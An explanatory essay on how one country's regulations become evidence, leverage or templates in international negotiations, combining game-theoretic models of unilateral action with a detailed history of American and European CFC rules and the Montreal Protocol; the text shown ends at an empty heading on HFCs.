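# How one country's regulations become evidence in later international negotiations

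## How a national rule can influence a treaty negotiation

A unilateral rule is a binding rule that one jurisdiction adopts before any international agreement requires it. The European Union counts as one jurisdiction because it legislates for its members. Governments often adopt such rules, and some later ask other states to accept the same duty by treaty. The United States restricted spray cans that ran on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) several years before the Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited those chemicals internationally. American and British regulators agreed on capital rules for banks before the first Basel Accord of 1988, and there are similar cases in emissions trading and tax. Governments that now regulate artificial intelligence may be in the same position. In each field, advocates of a treaty can point to a country where the duty already exists and argue that others could meet it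 too.

In October 1984, an expert used his country's experience to defend a proposed cut in CFC emissions. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) had convened legal and technical experts in Geneva to draft a convention on the ozone layer and a protocol on CFCs. One proposal was to cut CFC emissions by 80 per cent within four years. According to UNEP's *Report of the Working Group on Its Work* (1984), some experts complained that this was "too forced a pace" and would impose unnecessary costs on countries. Another replied that his country had already exceeded the required rate "without adverse effect". The report does not name the countries.

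The reply was good, but it settled less than it seemed to, because the speaker could vouch only for one country's costs and the people objecting were worried about their own.

### Three roles and four kinds of feasibility

The Geneva reply used a national rule as feasibility evidence, which shows others whether they can meet a duty, at what cost, and whether officials can administer it. A rule can also give the country that made it leverage over other states, for example by closing a market to goods that do not comply. Leverage works whether or not anybody learns that the duty is cheap to meet. A rule can also serve as a template when negotiators copy its definitions, numbers or procedures into an international text. At the same Geneva session, the expert from the European Economic Community offered such a template by reading out the definition of "production capacity" from the Community's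 own CFC decisions.

One rule may play all of these roles at once, but each calls for a different answer. If the rule is presented as evidence of feasibility, a delegate can reply that costs are higher at home. That reply doesn't help when the rule closes a market, because the cost of refusing then matters as well as the cost of complying. If the rule is used as a template, the natural complaint is that its wording suits the industry of the country that wrote it. A copied definition is also weak evidence that anyone changed their mind about costs, since drafters borrow wording for convenience.

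"Feasible" also has several meanings. A requirement is technically feasible if a workable method or substitute exists, and economically feasible if firms and consumers can bear the cost. It is administratively feasible if officials can define what they are regulating, measure it and catch violators, and politically feasible if a government can adopt the requirement and keep it despite opposition from people who lose by it. Delegates in Geneva raised all four kinds of feasibility in one week, from the supply of propellants to the reluctance of developing countries to join a treaty that might shut them out of production.

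A rule that a legislature has just passed is evidence of political feasibility in that country, but of little else. Negotiators need several years of enforcement and compliance data before they can use it as evidence of the other three.

Evidence that a substitute works transfers more easily between countries than evidence of what compliance costs. Thomas Gladwin, Judith Ugelow and Ingo Walter of New York University's business school interviewed European aerosol and chemical firms for a chapter in Siebert's *Global Environmental Resources* (1982). American manufacturers had by then moved many products to hydrocarbon propellants, and European firms could skip the research phase by buying the cans and analysing them. But British law required household-grade hydrocarbons to have an identifiable smell, a serious handicap for anyone selling perfume, and France heavily taxed the alcohol that manufacturers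 needed to make hydrocarbon sprays less flammable. An American compliance report would not have shown either obstacle.

### Why other countries may relax

The standard formal objection to acting first concerns incentives and leaves evidence aside entirely. It comes from Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, a model of two countries that share one pollutant. In the version that Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, uses as a starting point, country i chooses a reduction qᵢ and receives a net benefit of

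Bᵢ(q) − Cᵢ(qᵢ),

where q is the total reduction by all countries. Benefits B depend on the total, because the pollutant mixes evenly around the globe. Costs C depend only on the country's own effort. Each further unit of reduction brings a smaller benefit than the last and costs more. A country that looks after itself therefore cuts until its own marginal benefit equals its own marginal cost, B′ᵢ(q) = C′ᵢ(qᵢ), and ignores the good it does abroad.

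Suppose a neighbour now cuts more. The total q rises, so the marginal benefit of the country's own last unit falls below its cost, and the country trims its effort. The size of the response is the slope of its reaction function,

B″ᵢ / (C″ᵢ − B″ᵢ),

which lies between −1 and 0 because B″ is negative and C″ positive. If marginal benefits fall exactly as fast as marginal costs rise, the slope is −½, and an extra ten tonnes from the neighbour leads the country to give back five. Economists call reductions of this sort strategic substitutes. More from one party makes less from the other worthwhile.

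To model a government that wants to set a good example, Hoel then adds to one country's payoff a term that grows with total reductions. If the two countries never negotiate, total emissions fall, though by less than the leader's own cut. If they negotiate afterwards, total emissions can be higher than if both countries had been selfish. This happens because the example changes the fallback position, which is what a country gets if the talks fail. A country that already benefits from its neighbour's cuts loses less if the talks collapse, so it can hold out for a softer deal.

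Konrad and Thum (2014), in *Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information*, reach a related conclusion for bargaining between countries that do not know each other's abatement costs. A unilateral commitment to high abatement uses up some of the gains that an agreement could have delivered, so the parties are less likely to reach an efficient one.

Nine years before Hoel's paper, Gladwin, Ugelow and Walter had expressed much the same worry about a real case. By their figures, the American ban on non-essential CFC aerosols had cut the country's share of world emissions from about 50 per cent to roughly 20. They thought this gave everyone else a "free ride" and might have seriously weakened American bargaining power. The ban had moved the United States from being one polluter among several towards being a victim of other countries' pollution, and the country had already made its easiest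 concession. But they also learned from interviews that British, French, Dutch and German aerosol firms were already changing their products along American lines, and some interviewees expected European governments to follow American regulation eventually, as they had in other areas. A model of pure strategic substitutes, in which one country's cuts lead others to cut less, would not predict this.

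Trade can also change how a country responds to emissions cuts elsewhere. *Free trade and global warming* (Copeland and Taylor, 2005) splits that response into free riding, carbon leakage (the shift of a regulated activity to places without the rule) and the effect of changes in the country's own income. With open trade, cuts by rich countries can lead poorer ones to cut as well, out of self-interest. Other countries could therefore respond to a first mover by either raising or lowering their emissions, depending on the economies involved.

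The bigger gap in Hoel's model for the question of evidence, though, is that it assumes every country already knows all the costs. Countries cannot learn anything from a first mover, so a national rule cannot change their views of those costs.

### When acting first can persuade

Brandt keeps Hoel's payoffs and changes what countries know. In the first case, where each country has its own costs and knows them privately, this makes matters worse. A country wants others to believe its costs are high, so that they expect less from it and do more themselves. It can prove this only by cutting so little that a low-cost country would never do the same. The informed country therefore acts unilaterally by cutting less, not more.

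The picture changes when costs are correlated. Brandt's main model has four assumptions:

- The cost of further cuts is the same in every country, either low (L) or high (H), and at the start nobody knows which.
- Any country can pay a fixed sum to find out, and the answer stays private.
- Countries make no further cuts while they think low costs unlikely, and only one country finds it worthwhile to investigate.
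- There is no way to verify a country's claims about what it found.

The informed country wants the others to believe that costs are low, whatever it has found, because they will then cut more. A consultant's report that costs are low is therefore no evidence that they are, because a government that had found high costs would have commissioned the same report.

What can separate the honest government from the other is a cut large enough to hurt. Write N(θ, q, ρ) for the net benefit of a country with true cost type θ that cuts by q, while the rest put probability ρ on low costs. A cut q* is convincing if

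N(L, q*, 1) ≥ N(L, q_L, 0) and N(H, q*, 1) ≤ N(H, q_H, 0),

where q_L and q_H are the cuts each type would choose if everyone knew its costs. By the first condition, a low-cost country would rather make the big cut and be believed than make its ordinary cut and be taken for a high-cost one. By the second, a high-cost country would rather be found out than pay for the pretence. Provided that a better reputation is worth more to a low-cost country than to a high-cost one, a cut satisfying both always exists. The country cuts more than it would have under full information, the others conclude that their own costs are low, and they cut more too. This is the opposite of Hoel's result, and the whole difference comes from letting one country's costs carry information about another's.

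Brandt also looks at how this happens inside the other governments, and that account seems more realistic for regulation. In it, industry groups lobby against cuts by claiming that the costs would be ruinous, and the claim works while the government has no better information. Once a foreign country has made the cut cheaply, the claim is much less convincing to a minister who has heard only from industry, and environmental groups gain a new argument.

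This result depends on conditions that real treaties may not meet. Brandt shows that acting first is not worthwhile unless countries' costs are sufficiently correlated. If a country's investigation can wrongly find that costs are low, acting first is worthwhile in even fewer cases. A unilateral cut is also poor evidence about damage, because one country's share of a global pollutant is usually too small for its cut to reveal how much harm the pollutant does. A first mover can therefore settle an argument about costs without helping to settle whether the harm justifies acting.

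The country most likely to act first is the one that most strongly expects others to respond. Its estimate is therefore probably too high, even if countries' estimates are right on average. Brandt compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who overvalued the prize. A government that has just passed a pioneering law is thus an unreliable judge of how strongly others will respond. Brandt adds that a first mover may earn something regardless of the response. Denmark's support for its wind turbine makers, for example, could be very profitable if other countries later cut their emissions and needed the equipment.

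*Leadership and Climate Policy* (Mideksa, 2021) puts the two mechanisms in the same model, which neither Hoel nor Brandt did. When the follower's marginal cost is constant, the follower reduces its abatement by one unit for each extra unit the leader undertakes. Total abatement is (v − k)/b, where v is the benefit of the first unit, b the rate at which marginal benefit falls, and k the unit cost, so the total does not depend on the leader's contribution. The leader's costly proof that k is low therefore shifts the burden from the follower to the leader without increasing total abatement.

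Mideksa finds that this problem can be overcome if the leader's abatement lowers the follower's costs as well as revealing them. A spillover of strength θ reduces the follower's unit cost from k to (1 − θx)k when the leader abates x. Once θ exceeds b/k, the follower alone abates more than both countries together would have without a leader. The European firms that began with American spray cans in the laboratory benefited from this kind of spillover. A rule that creates a cheap substitute does more for a later treaty than one that only shows existing substitutes are affordable, although the two can look alike to outsiders.

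Brandt calls the lack of any means of verification probably his most critical assumption. It is also the one that regulation most often violates, because regulators publish inspection results, firms publish accounts, and foreign officials can visit. In one version of Mideksa's model, the leader can make its technology transparent. The leader always prefers to do so because it no longer needs extra abatement to be believed. When spillovers are small, the world as a whole can lose from transparency because that extra abatement disappears. For a negotiator who only wants to know what a rule costs, published compliance records are still better evidence than extra abatement.

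### A costly rule may reveal something else

An expensive early move can also be a sign of enthusiasm. Jakob and Lessmann (2011), in *Signaling in International Environmental Agreements*, model a bargain in which a rich region, North, pays a poorer region, South, to reduce emissions. South does not know how much North really values the result. If North values it little, it will take the benefit and skip the payment, so a suspicious South refuses a deal that both would want if South knew the truth. North can remove the suspicion by first cutting emissions itself, at a loss. For this to work, North's benefit b has to satisfy

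b < c / (1 + δγ) if it is low, and b > (c + δT) / (1 + δ) if it is high,

where c is the cost of North's cut, T the payment to South, γ the chance that cheating goes unnoticed, and δ the weight of the later period relative to the earlier one. Their numerical example sets c at 8 per cent of world output, T at 3.27 per cent and γ at 0.2, with a high benefit of 6 per cent and a low one of 3. Early action then separates the two types for any δ between 0.73 and 8.33, a comfortable range. South has its own signal, which is to refuse and wait, in order to prove that it values the cut too little to accept a small payment. Both signals burn resources that full information would have saved.

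Brandt and Nannerup (2013), in *Unilateral actions as signals of high damage costs*, apply similar reasoning to emission cuts made before a negotiation over targets. A country that cuts early convinces others that it suffers badly from the pollution, and under the kinds of agreement Brandt and Nannerup consider, the others accept larger reductions. Total emissions fall, again contrary to Hoel. Whether the country gains from this reputation depends on the agreement, because being known to suffer badly also leaves it with a stricter target.

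A country may regulate before it has to because compliance is cheap, or because its government cares enough to accept high costs. Other countries learn something about their own costs only in the first case. A strict rule alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and a delegate with no other evidence is likely to be told that the country's voters are unusually concerned about the environment. Data from after the rule took effect can help, including prices, lost sales, plant closures and the number of exemptions firms requested. In the Geneva exchange, the most important words were "without adverse effect".

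### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Country A has imposed a limit on some pollutant, and country B is deciding whether to sign a treaty with the same limit. B starts with a probability of 0.3 that costs are low. If they are, B expects A's compliance to look cheap with probability 0.8. If costs are high, compliance might still look cheap, through luck or lax enforcement, with probability 0.2. A's firms then comply cheaply. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A's costs are low rises to

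(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

That is a large change from a single case, and if B were sure its costs matched A's, it would now think low costs more likely than not. But B might think there is only an even chance that they match, and that otherwise A's experience is irrelevant and the old figure of 0.3 stands. B's probability of low costs is then 0.5 × 0.63 + 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.47. If B signs only above 0.5, it stays out, even though A's evidence is sound. To sign, B would have to put the chance of a match above about 60 per cent.

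An opponent of the treaty has two good arguments. The first is that A is different from B, which lowers the transferable share of the evidence. The second is that A's rule would have looked cheap even if its costs were high, perhaps because A's firms were already leaving the business. If that raises the chance of a cheap-looking result under high costs from 0.2 to 0.4, the estimated probability that A's costs are low reaches only 0.46, and B stays out even if all the evidence transfers. Advocates can look for a second case. If another country with the same costs as A had independently produced a result of the same quality, the estimated probability that costs are low in those two countries would reach about 0.87, and the estimate for B would reach 0.59 with the transferable share still at one half.

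Leverage lowers the threshold at which B signs without changing B's belief about the costs. Suppose B gains G from signing if costs are low, loses L if they are high, and faces a penalty M for staying out, such as a lost market. B signs when its belief that costs are low exceeds (L − M) / (G + L). With G and L both equal to 1 and no penalty, the threshold is 0.5, as above. A penalty of 0.2 lowers it to 0.4, so B signs with its belief still at 0.47. Anyone who later saw only B's signature might well conclude that A's experience had persuaded B, when the threat to B's exports made the difference.

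### How to tell whether a rule had influence

A resemblance between a national rule and a later treaty proves little, because countries may sign a treaty under pressure or because the evidence persuaded them. The rule and the treaty may also have both followed from the same change in technology, or the treaty's drafters may have found the rule's wording convenient. A claim that the rule influenced the treaty needs evidence of who cited the rule, in what record, how opponents answered, and what changed in the text.

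Governments promote their own laws, and by Brandt's reasoning, a country that wants others to act would call its rule cheap whether or not it was. A citation is much stronger evidence of the rule's influence if it comes from a state that had been reluctant to act or an industry that would have to pay. Minutes and submissions from the time are better evidence than memoirs, which are written with knowledge of the outcome and may exaggerate the writer's role. A national agency's press release shows only that the agency hoped to have influence.

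Opponents' answers show what role the rule played and which kind of feasibility was in dispute. If they say that their plants are older or their taxes are different, they are disputing whether the rule would work in their own countries, and have more or less conceded that it worked where it was tried. If they complain about market access, they are responding to leverage. Silence is hard to interpret, because delegates also ignore arguments they consider irrelevant.

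The hardest test of influence is whether the treaty text changed. A number, date, definition or exemption should differ between drafts in a way that follows the citation, and ideally in a way the rule's opponents had been resisting. The Geneva exchange has a citation, a record from the time and an objection on costs, though the speaker is anonymous. It does not meet this test because the session ended with a draft that set out the competing alternatives for a later meeting to discuss.

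## Bans on CFC spray cans and the Montreal Protocol

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that do not burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers first used them in refrigerators, and later to propel sprays, blow plastic foam and clean electronic parts. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that the stability of these compounds made them dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks the molecule down, so it drifts up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits it and frees a chlorine atom. The chlorine destroys ozone in two steps:

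Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so a thinner ozone layer means more skin cancer and crop damage.

CFCs also stay in the air for decades. John Hoffman of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculated in 1986 that of 100 kilograms of CFC-11 released in 1987, 84 would remain in 2000 and 56 in 2030. According to the summary of Hoffman's paper in UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986), emissions would have had to fall by 85 per cent just to hold the concentration steady. Neither the American nor the European rule cut emissions by nearly that much.

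### Two rules for the same chemicals

In March 1978 the EPA and two other American agencies banned CFCs as aerosol propellants except for uses they considered essential. Aerosols then accounted for more than half of American CFC consumption. In the preamble to a later rule, *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993), the EPA estimated that the ban had cut CFC use in aerosols by about 95 per cent and total American consumption by nearly half.

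The ban probably deserves only part of the credit. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFC propellants, and other large consumer brands followed. These decisions put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC sales at risk before there was a federal ban, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of how DuPont, the largest CFC producer, dealt with regulation.

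The European Economic Community chose a different target. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 26 March 1980 concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1980) required member states to stop their industries from adding capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common types, and to cut the use of both in aerosol cans by at least 30 per cent from 1976 levels by the end of 1981. West German industry had already promised its government a 30 per cent cut by the end of 1979, measured from the higher level of 1975.

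The Americans took one product off the market and left every other use alone, while the Europeans capped production capacity and asked for a modest cut in spray cans. *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019) attributes part of the difference to law, since American agencies could ban a substance while scientists still disagreed and European ones needed certainty. The European decision of 1980 does not fit this explanation well, because the ministers described their own cut as "a precautionary measure". Militello's trade explanation is more convincing. American producers sold CFCs mainly at home, whereas France, Italy and Britain exported them in many other goods and had more trade to lose.

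### Each side proposes its own law

Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the United States, which diplomats called the Toronto Group, sponsored a joint draft protocol at the October 1984 session in Geneva. By the next session, in January 1985, the group had six members and had turned its draft into a list of options from which each country would choose one. The European Community's counter-proposal offered no such choice. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) prints the two proposals' control articles one after the other, and each closely matches its sponsors' domestic laws.

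| | Rule already in force | Proposal for every country |
|---|---|---|
| United States and the Toronto Group | American ban on non-essential aerosols; about 95 per cent less CFC in aerosols | Within four years, one of: 80 per cent less CFC in aerosols; a ban on non-essential aerosols; 70 per cent less in aerosols plus a freeze on production capacity; 20 per cent less CFC in all uses |
| European Economic Community | Freeze on capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12; 30 per cent less in aerosols than in 1976 | Freeze on capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12; 30 per cent less in aerosols than in 1976, within two years |

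The Community's proposal copied its own decision, including the base year. The Toronto Group's menu was more flexible, and its three aerosol options also covered exports after six years. But it measured every cut from the year of each country's highest use, which for the United States came before its aerosol ban. The American delegate openly presented this as an advantage, saying the menu would "reward past action by Governments".

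The Community already met the terms of its own proposal, and the United States had very little left to do to meet its own. Each could therefore fairly cite its existing rules as evidence that its proposed obligation was feasible. The other delegations could also see that each was supporting a treaty that would require little or nothing new of its own industry, and that neither would offer more than its existing rules already required.

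The working group could not choose between the two articles, so it sent both to the diplomatic conference in Vienna as alternatives. In March 1985 the conference adopted a framework convention on research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs.

### An American study and four readings of it

In October 1984, delegates had an American study of the switch to substitute propellants, mostly hydrocarbons such as propane and butane. It found considerable financial savings with no significant loss in safety or convenience. This was very favourable evidence that the switch was feasible, and UNEP's *Report of the Working Group on Its Work at the First Part* (1984) records four different uses of it.

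One expert concluded that market forces alone might reduce CFC use, so no protocol was necessary. Others replied that markets did not work automatically and that conditions varied from country to country. Another argued against the four-year deadline by citing the study's qualification that any timetable should leave time to build enough capacity for aerosol-grade hydrocarbons. Yet another cited its assessment that other countries could probably save on the same relative scale.

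British and French firms had mostly kept CFCs in their spray cans even though hydrocarbons were already cheaper. This counts against the serious argument that no treaty is needed where compliance saves firms money, an argument that delegates support when they show that a duty is cheap. In interviews for their chapter in Siebert's volume, Gladwin, Ugelow and Walter found several reasons why firms had not switched: the smell and alcohol-tax problems, the expense of making filling plants safe for flammable gas, and the risk of losing customers. S. C. Johnson had switched all its products in 1976, and its market share fell from 8 to 7 per cent the following year, which British manufacturers cited as a reason for their reluctance.

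The Community's own statistics did not support the market view either. The Commission, its executive body, attributed the fall in aerosol use between 1976 and 1983 mainly to action by the United States, Canada, the Community and the Scandinavian countries.

A stronger objection was that other countries might not save money as the United States had. At the Leesburg workshop in 1986, an Austrian official explained that about 70 per cent of propellants in Austria were CFCs because the law there restricted flammable ones, so hydrocarbons were not a realistic alternative. Two Japanese trade associations predicted very large losses for an aerosol industry made up mostly of small companies. Both objections could hold even if the American figures were correct, and the study offered only a general guess about other countries.

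The sponsors also acknowledged the limits of their evidence. In January 1985 the Canadian delegate said that effective alternatives for sprays cost even less than CFCs, but that those for refrigeration and foam were costly. The American ban on sprays therefore did not show what it would cost to replace CFCs in the uses that were growing.

### A limit that nobody had reached

The Community also had experience with its own measure, the capacity freeze. In *Some Observations on the Alternative Control Measures Proposed for Article 2* (27 February 1985), the Commission of the European Communities attacked the Toronto Group's menu and defended the freeze, stating that the Community had not met "any particular problem" in applying it.

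The reason, given on the same page, is that European plants were running at about 65 per cent of capacity. The freeze was set at 480,000 tonnes a year, so production was about 310,000 tonnes and could grow by about half before the limit constrained any firm. The Commission estimated that this would happen around 2000 if sales for other uses kept growing at their recent rate.

A limit that doesn't bind will look cheap whether the real cost of obeying it is high or low. In the Bayesian example in the previous section, country B began with a probability of 0.3 that costs were low. If the result was certain to look cheap either way, seeing it should leave B's probability at 0.3. The Community's experience did show that officials could agree on a definition of capacity, and checking a small number of producers is easier than policing thousands of users. The final treaty used this advantage over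 product bans.

The Community's argument about imports was weaker. Its delegate told the October 1984 session that the freeze had not diverted much demand to foreign suppliers, but buyers had no reason to import while a third of European factories' capacity was idle.

Other delegations also objected to the effects the freeze would have once it began to limit production. The American delegate argued in January 1985 that irreparable damage might occur before the freeze limited production, and that the later cuts would fall on more essential uses. The freeze would also fix market shares in favour of existing producers, to the disadvantage of developing countries. Another objection was that a freeze on capacity is hardest on countries whose plants are already busy, and it later became clear how much this mattered to the Americans. By 1986 American firms had closed about 30 per cent of their CFC-11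 and CFC-12 capacity and European firms had closed none, so a worldwide freeze would have preserved Europe's spare capacity.

### The Community's case against an aerosol-only rule

The strongest part of the Commission's paper was its arithmetic, which used Chemical Manufacturers Association figures for the 20 producers in Western Europe, most of the Americas, Australia and Japan. Between 1976 and 1983 their annual sales of CFC-11 and CFC-12 for aerosols fell from 432,000 tonnes to 212,000. Sales for other uses rose from 318,000 tonnes to 433,000, or 4.5 per cent a year. This growth offset about half of the fall in aerosols, and total sales fell from 750,000 tonnes to 645,000.

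The Commission then asked what would happen if aerosol use never rose again and other uses grew by 3 per cent a year, which was slower than their recent pace. Annual output t years after 1983, in thousands of tonnes, would be

212 + 433 × 1.03ᵗ.

Under this formula, output reaches 1,800 in about 2027, nearly three times the 1983 total. Spray cans make little difference in the long run. If every country had banned CFC aerosols completely in 1983, the first term would be zero and output would reach 1,800 in about 2031. If aerosol sales had returned to their 1976 level and stayed there, it would reach 1,800 in about 2022. A complete ban therefore delays that level of output by nine years at most. The Commission called the Toronto Group's proposal "a multi-option to disaster".

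The jibe left out the fourth option, a 20 per cent cut in all uses, which would have limited refrigeration and foam as well. The Commission objected that countries choosing that option could still produce without limit for export. But the argument was right about a rule confined to aerosols, and American experience supported it. According to a later EPA account, CFC use in refrigeration, foam and solvents grew so much after the ban that total American use had passed its pre-1974 level by 1985.

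The same method can be used against the Community's own plan. The Commission proposed to let world capacity rise to 1.55 times 1983 production, the European ratio, or about 1 million tonnes. At 3 per cent growth, the world would have reached that ceiling in about 2003 and could have increased production every year until then. Those twenty years mattered because most CFC-11 is still in the air decades after its release.

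At Leesburg, Irving Mintzer of the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, estimated how much chlorine the atmosphere would contain by 2075 under different policies. With no controls, the level would reach 14 parts per billion. Limits on particular uses would bring it to between 12 and 14, because producers would sell to the uses that remained legal, and a cap at existing capacity would bring it to about 11. Freezing production at its 1984 level would hold it to 7, much lower than under anything either bloc had offered in 1985.

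Guy Brasseur, whose calculations the Commission itself had submitted, found that adding an aerosol ban to a capacity cap would reduce ozone loss in 2100 from 4 per cent under the cap alone to 3 per cent. The two domestic rules would therefore have worked better together than either did separately.

### What the United States had given away

Gladwin, Ugelow and Walter had predicted some of this trouble. Their main worry, described in the previous section, was that the ban left the United States with less to bargain with. They reasoned from a diagram with two polluters, the United States and the rest of the world. Both start with equal emissions, but the Americans care more about the damage and can cut more cheaply. As in Hoel's model, each party acting alone ignores the benefit of its cuts to the other, so together they cut less than would be best for both.

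In this model, a good agreement requires the United States to cut more than other countries and perhaps to pay them as well, so making its cheap cuts before the talks begin is a poor idea. Gladwin, Ugelow and Walter thought the American government had "given away" reductions for very few concessions, and that the remaining reductions would cost far more. They suggested it might have to bargain with other things, such as trade concessions, foreign aid and even troop levels.

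The talks of 1984 and 1985 partly support them. The Toronto Group's base year looks like an attempt to get credit for a cut already made, and the Community did not accept it. But two developments since their interviews weakened the objection. The first was the growth of American refrigeration and foam. By 1985 the United States accounted for 29 per cent of world CFC consumption, compared with the figure of about 20 per cent that Gladwin, Ugelow and Walter had calculated for the period just after the ban. This growth was bad for the ozone layer, but it gave the United States large reductions to offer again, which restored some of the leverage it had lost through the ban.

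The diagram treats the United States as one actor, but American producers bore their own losses from the ban. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that they lost 20 per cent of the world market because of it. European companies kept selling to aerosol makers while American plants stood idle, and the real price of American CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. A government that regulates alone may lose bargaining power but gain a domestic industry that wants foreign competitors to face the same rules.

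### What broke the deadlock

Richard Benedick, the American diplomat who chaired the Leesburg workshop, described the failure of 1985 as two blocs each telling the other what it had done and asking, in effect, "why don't you do the same?" Within about a year of the workshop, both blocs had agreed to measures that neither had already taken. Four changes of unequal importance could explain this.

British scientists reported in the spring of 1985 that ozone over Antarctica was collapsing every southern spring. No model had predicted a loss so fast or so large. Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole a political trigger, if not a scientific one, because the public could picture a hole but not a declining trend. Militello thinks the discovery had a negligible effect on the negotiations. The written record supports a position between these two. At Leesburg the NASA scientist Robert Watson advised delegates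 not to let the Antarctic findings influence their approach to a protocol until researchers had had a year or two to explain them. Yet at the next session, in December 1986, UNEP's deputy head mentioned the hole in the opening speech, and Argentina's delegate expressed concern about depletion close to South America. Scientists did not establish that chlorine was the cause until after the protocol was signed. The hole therefore made delay harder to defend, but it provided no evidence about what a cut would cost.

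The second change was the prospect of another American rule. The EPA had proposed in 1980 to extend its controls beyond aerosols, but did not pursue the proposal under the Reagan administration. By 1986 its officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 per cent cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating. Joe Steed, environmental manager of DuPont's CFC division, and Kevin Fay, director of an American industry alliance, came to believe that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless industry acted first. For these companies, an international limit was the milder alternative, and it would also apply to their European rivals.

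DuPont reversed its position because of this and its own scientific review. Steed and a colleague began the review in June 1986, using the methods of a recent World Meteorological Organization assessment, and found that growing production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They recommended holding production at existing levels, and senior managers agreed. In September, after the industry alliance had announced its own change of position, DuPont declared its support for international limits. Falkner writes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont "single-handedly destroyed" the united industry front. He reports that the company had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s. It later dropped the work, then revived it in 1986.

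DuPont said that it had followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe, who interviewed its officials, think that profit mattered as well. CFC-11 and CFC-12 earned little by then, and substitutes were likely to sell for five to ten times as much. Customers would not pay that while the old chemicals were legal, so the market for substitutes depended on government regulation. Either motive could explain DuPont's support for limits, and the company had an obvious interest in crediting the science. The limits it first supported would have frozen output rather than cut it, and it preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years to the EPA's ten.

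Industry's change of position provided evidence that the American ban on CFC spray cans could not. No country had a rule in force that cut CFCs in refrigerators, foam or electronics, but firms that had fought controls for a decade now conceded that substitutes could be ready within about five years. This forecast was weaker evidence than compliance data, but it was the only evidence of any weight on the uses that mattered most. The American ban contributed indirectly by damaging DuPont's business and making a second ban believable, which changed industry's incentives. The records of savings on hairspray had little to do with that influence.

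European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough, and they would accept only limits that left room for their output to grow. Atochem, the French producer, opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

The Leesburg workshop in September 1986 probably matters least as a cause, since DuPont's review had started three months earlier. But it made both sides examine their proposals in front of each other, using the same data. The president of the European aerosol federation argued there that controlling a single source would not work in the long term, which was the Community's criticism of the Americans. Several experts doubted that the European limit would reduce emissions at all.

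A Canadian paper proposed getting around the quarrel by setting one global limit on emissions and dividing it into national limits according to population and national income. Each government could choose how to meet its own limit. Some experts liked the idea, but at the December session others doubted that emissions could be measured accurately, and two delegates from developing countries called the proposals unfair to poorer states. One argued that the 75 per cent weight on income discriminated against these states.

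By December 1986 the United States and the European Community had both stopped proposing their domestic rules as the model for a treaty. According to UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986), the United States now proposed a freeze at or near current levels, followed by scheduled reductions that might reach 95 per cent. It no longer asked others to ban spray cans. The Community suggested limiting production, possibly at 1986 levels, as a first stage. With plants running as they had in 1985, limiting production instead of capacity lowered the European ceiling by about a third. This was the first European offer that would have restricted European output immediately.

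### What the 1987 text took from each side

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Parties agreed to freeze production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, and then to cut them in stages to half that level by the end of the 1990s. They also agreed to a freeze on three halons, related chemicals used to fight fires. Developing countries could delay compliance by ten years, and parties agreed to restrict trade with countries that stayed out.

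The protocol did not adopt the American ban on spray cans or the European Community's freeze on capacity. It also dropped the 95 per cent figure for American aerosols, the 30 per cent figure for European ones, the Community's base year of 1976 and the Toronto Group's year of maximum use. The parties measured cuts against 1986 levels instead, so the United States received no credit for its 1978 ban. The loss was smaller than it would have been a few years earlier, because American consumption had already recovered.

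The protocol kept parts of each side's approach. The Community had argued since 1984 that governments should limit the total supply and let the market decide which uses to give up, and the protocol does this for production. It also limits consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. A Swedish paper at Leesburg had defined national "net use" in nearly this way, and someone in the discussion suggested calling it consumption. The American draft of December 1986 had a similar formula under the name "adjusted production". The formula came out of the talks themselves, since neither the American ban nor the European decision contained it.

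The schedule of cuts, the wider list of chemicals and the idea of regular review came from the United States, though the Community had also asked for a review by 1986, and Canada had wanted one every three to five years. The United States gave way on other points. According to *Impasse Broken; Formal Approval Due Today*, an Associated Press report from Montreal in the Los Angeles Times, American negotiators had wanted the treaty to depend on ratification by countries responsible for 90 per cent of the world's CFCs, but settled for about two-thirds. They had also resisted treating the Community as a single unit because they feared that some members would ignore the treaty. A compromise from New Zealand gave the Community overall responsibility on condition that all twelve members ratified.

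The preamble contains the clearest trace of feasibility evidence. The draft of January 1985 had one clause noting the measures that countries had already taken, and another stating that governments could control aerosol emissions "relatively economically". The final preamble kept a version of the first clause. Negotiators dropped the second when they stopped concentrating on aerosols, so the treaty omitted the one finding that the American ban had established.

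Militello describes the protocol as a way of imposing on the world a level of protection that the United States already had. That claim is too strong. American firms had adapted to life without CFC sprays, and this gave them an advantage over competitors who had not, but a 50 per cent cut from 1986 required changes in American refrigeration, foam and electronics that no American law had yet demanded. (A different challenge, that the treaty merely codified cuts already under way, comes up in the comparison of cases.)

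The ban was most useful as evidence for countries that had not yet acted. In 1974 aerosols accounted for 65.9 per cent of CFC use in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A country with that pattern could have met the whole 50 per cent cut by copying the American ban, so American experience covered nearly everything it was promising to do. The United States, having already made that cut, was promising a harder one, and no country had the experience to show what it would cost.

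### The second round: HFCs

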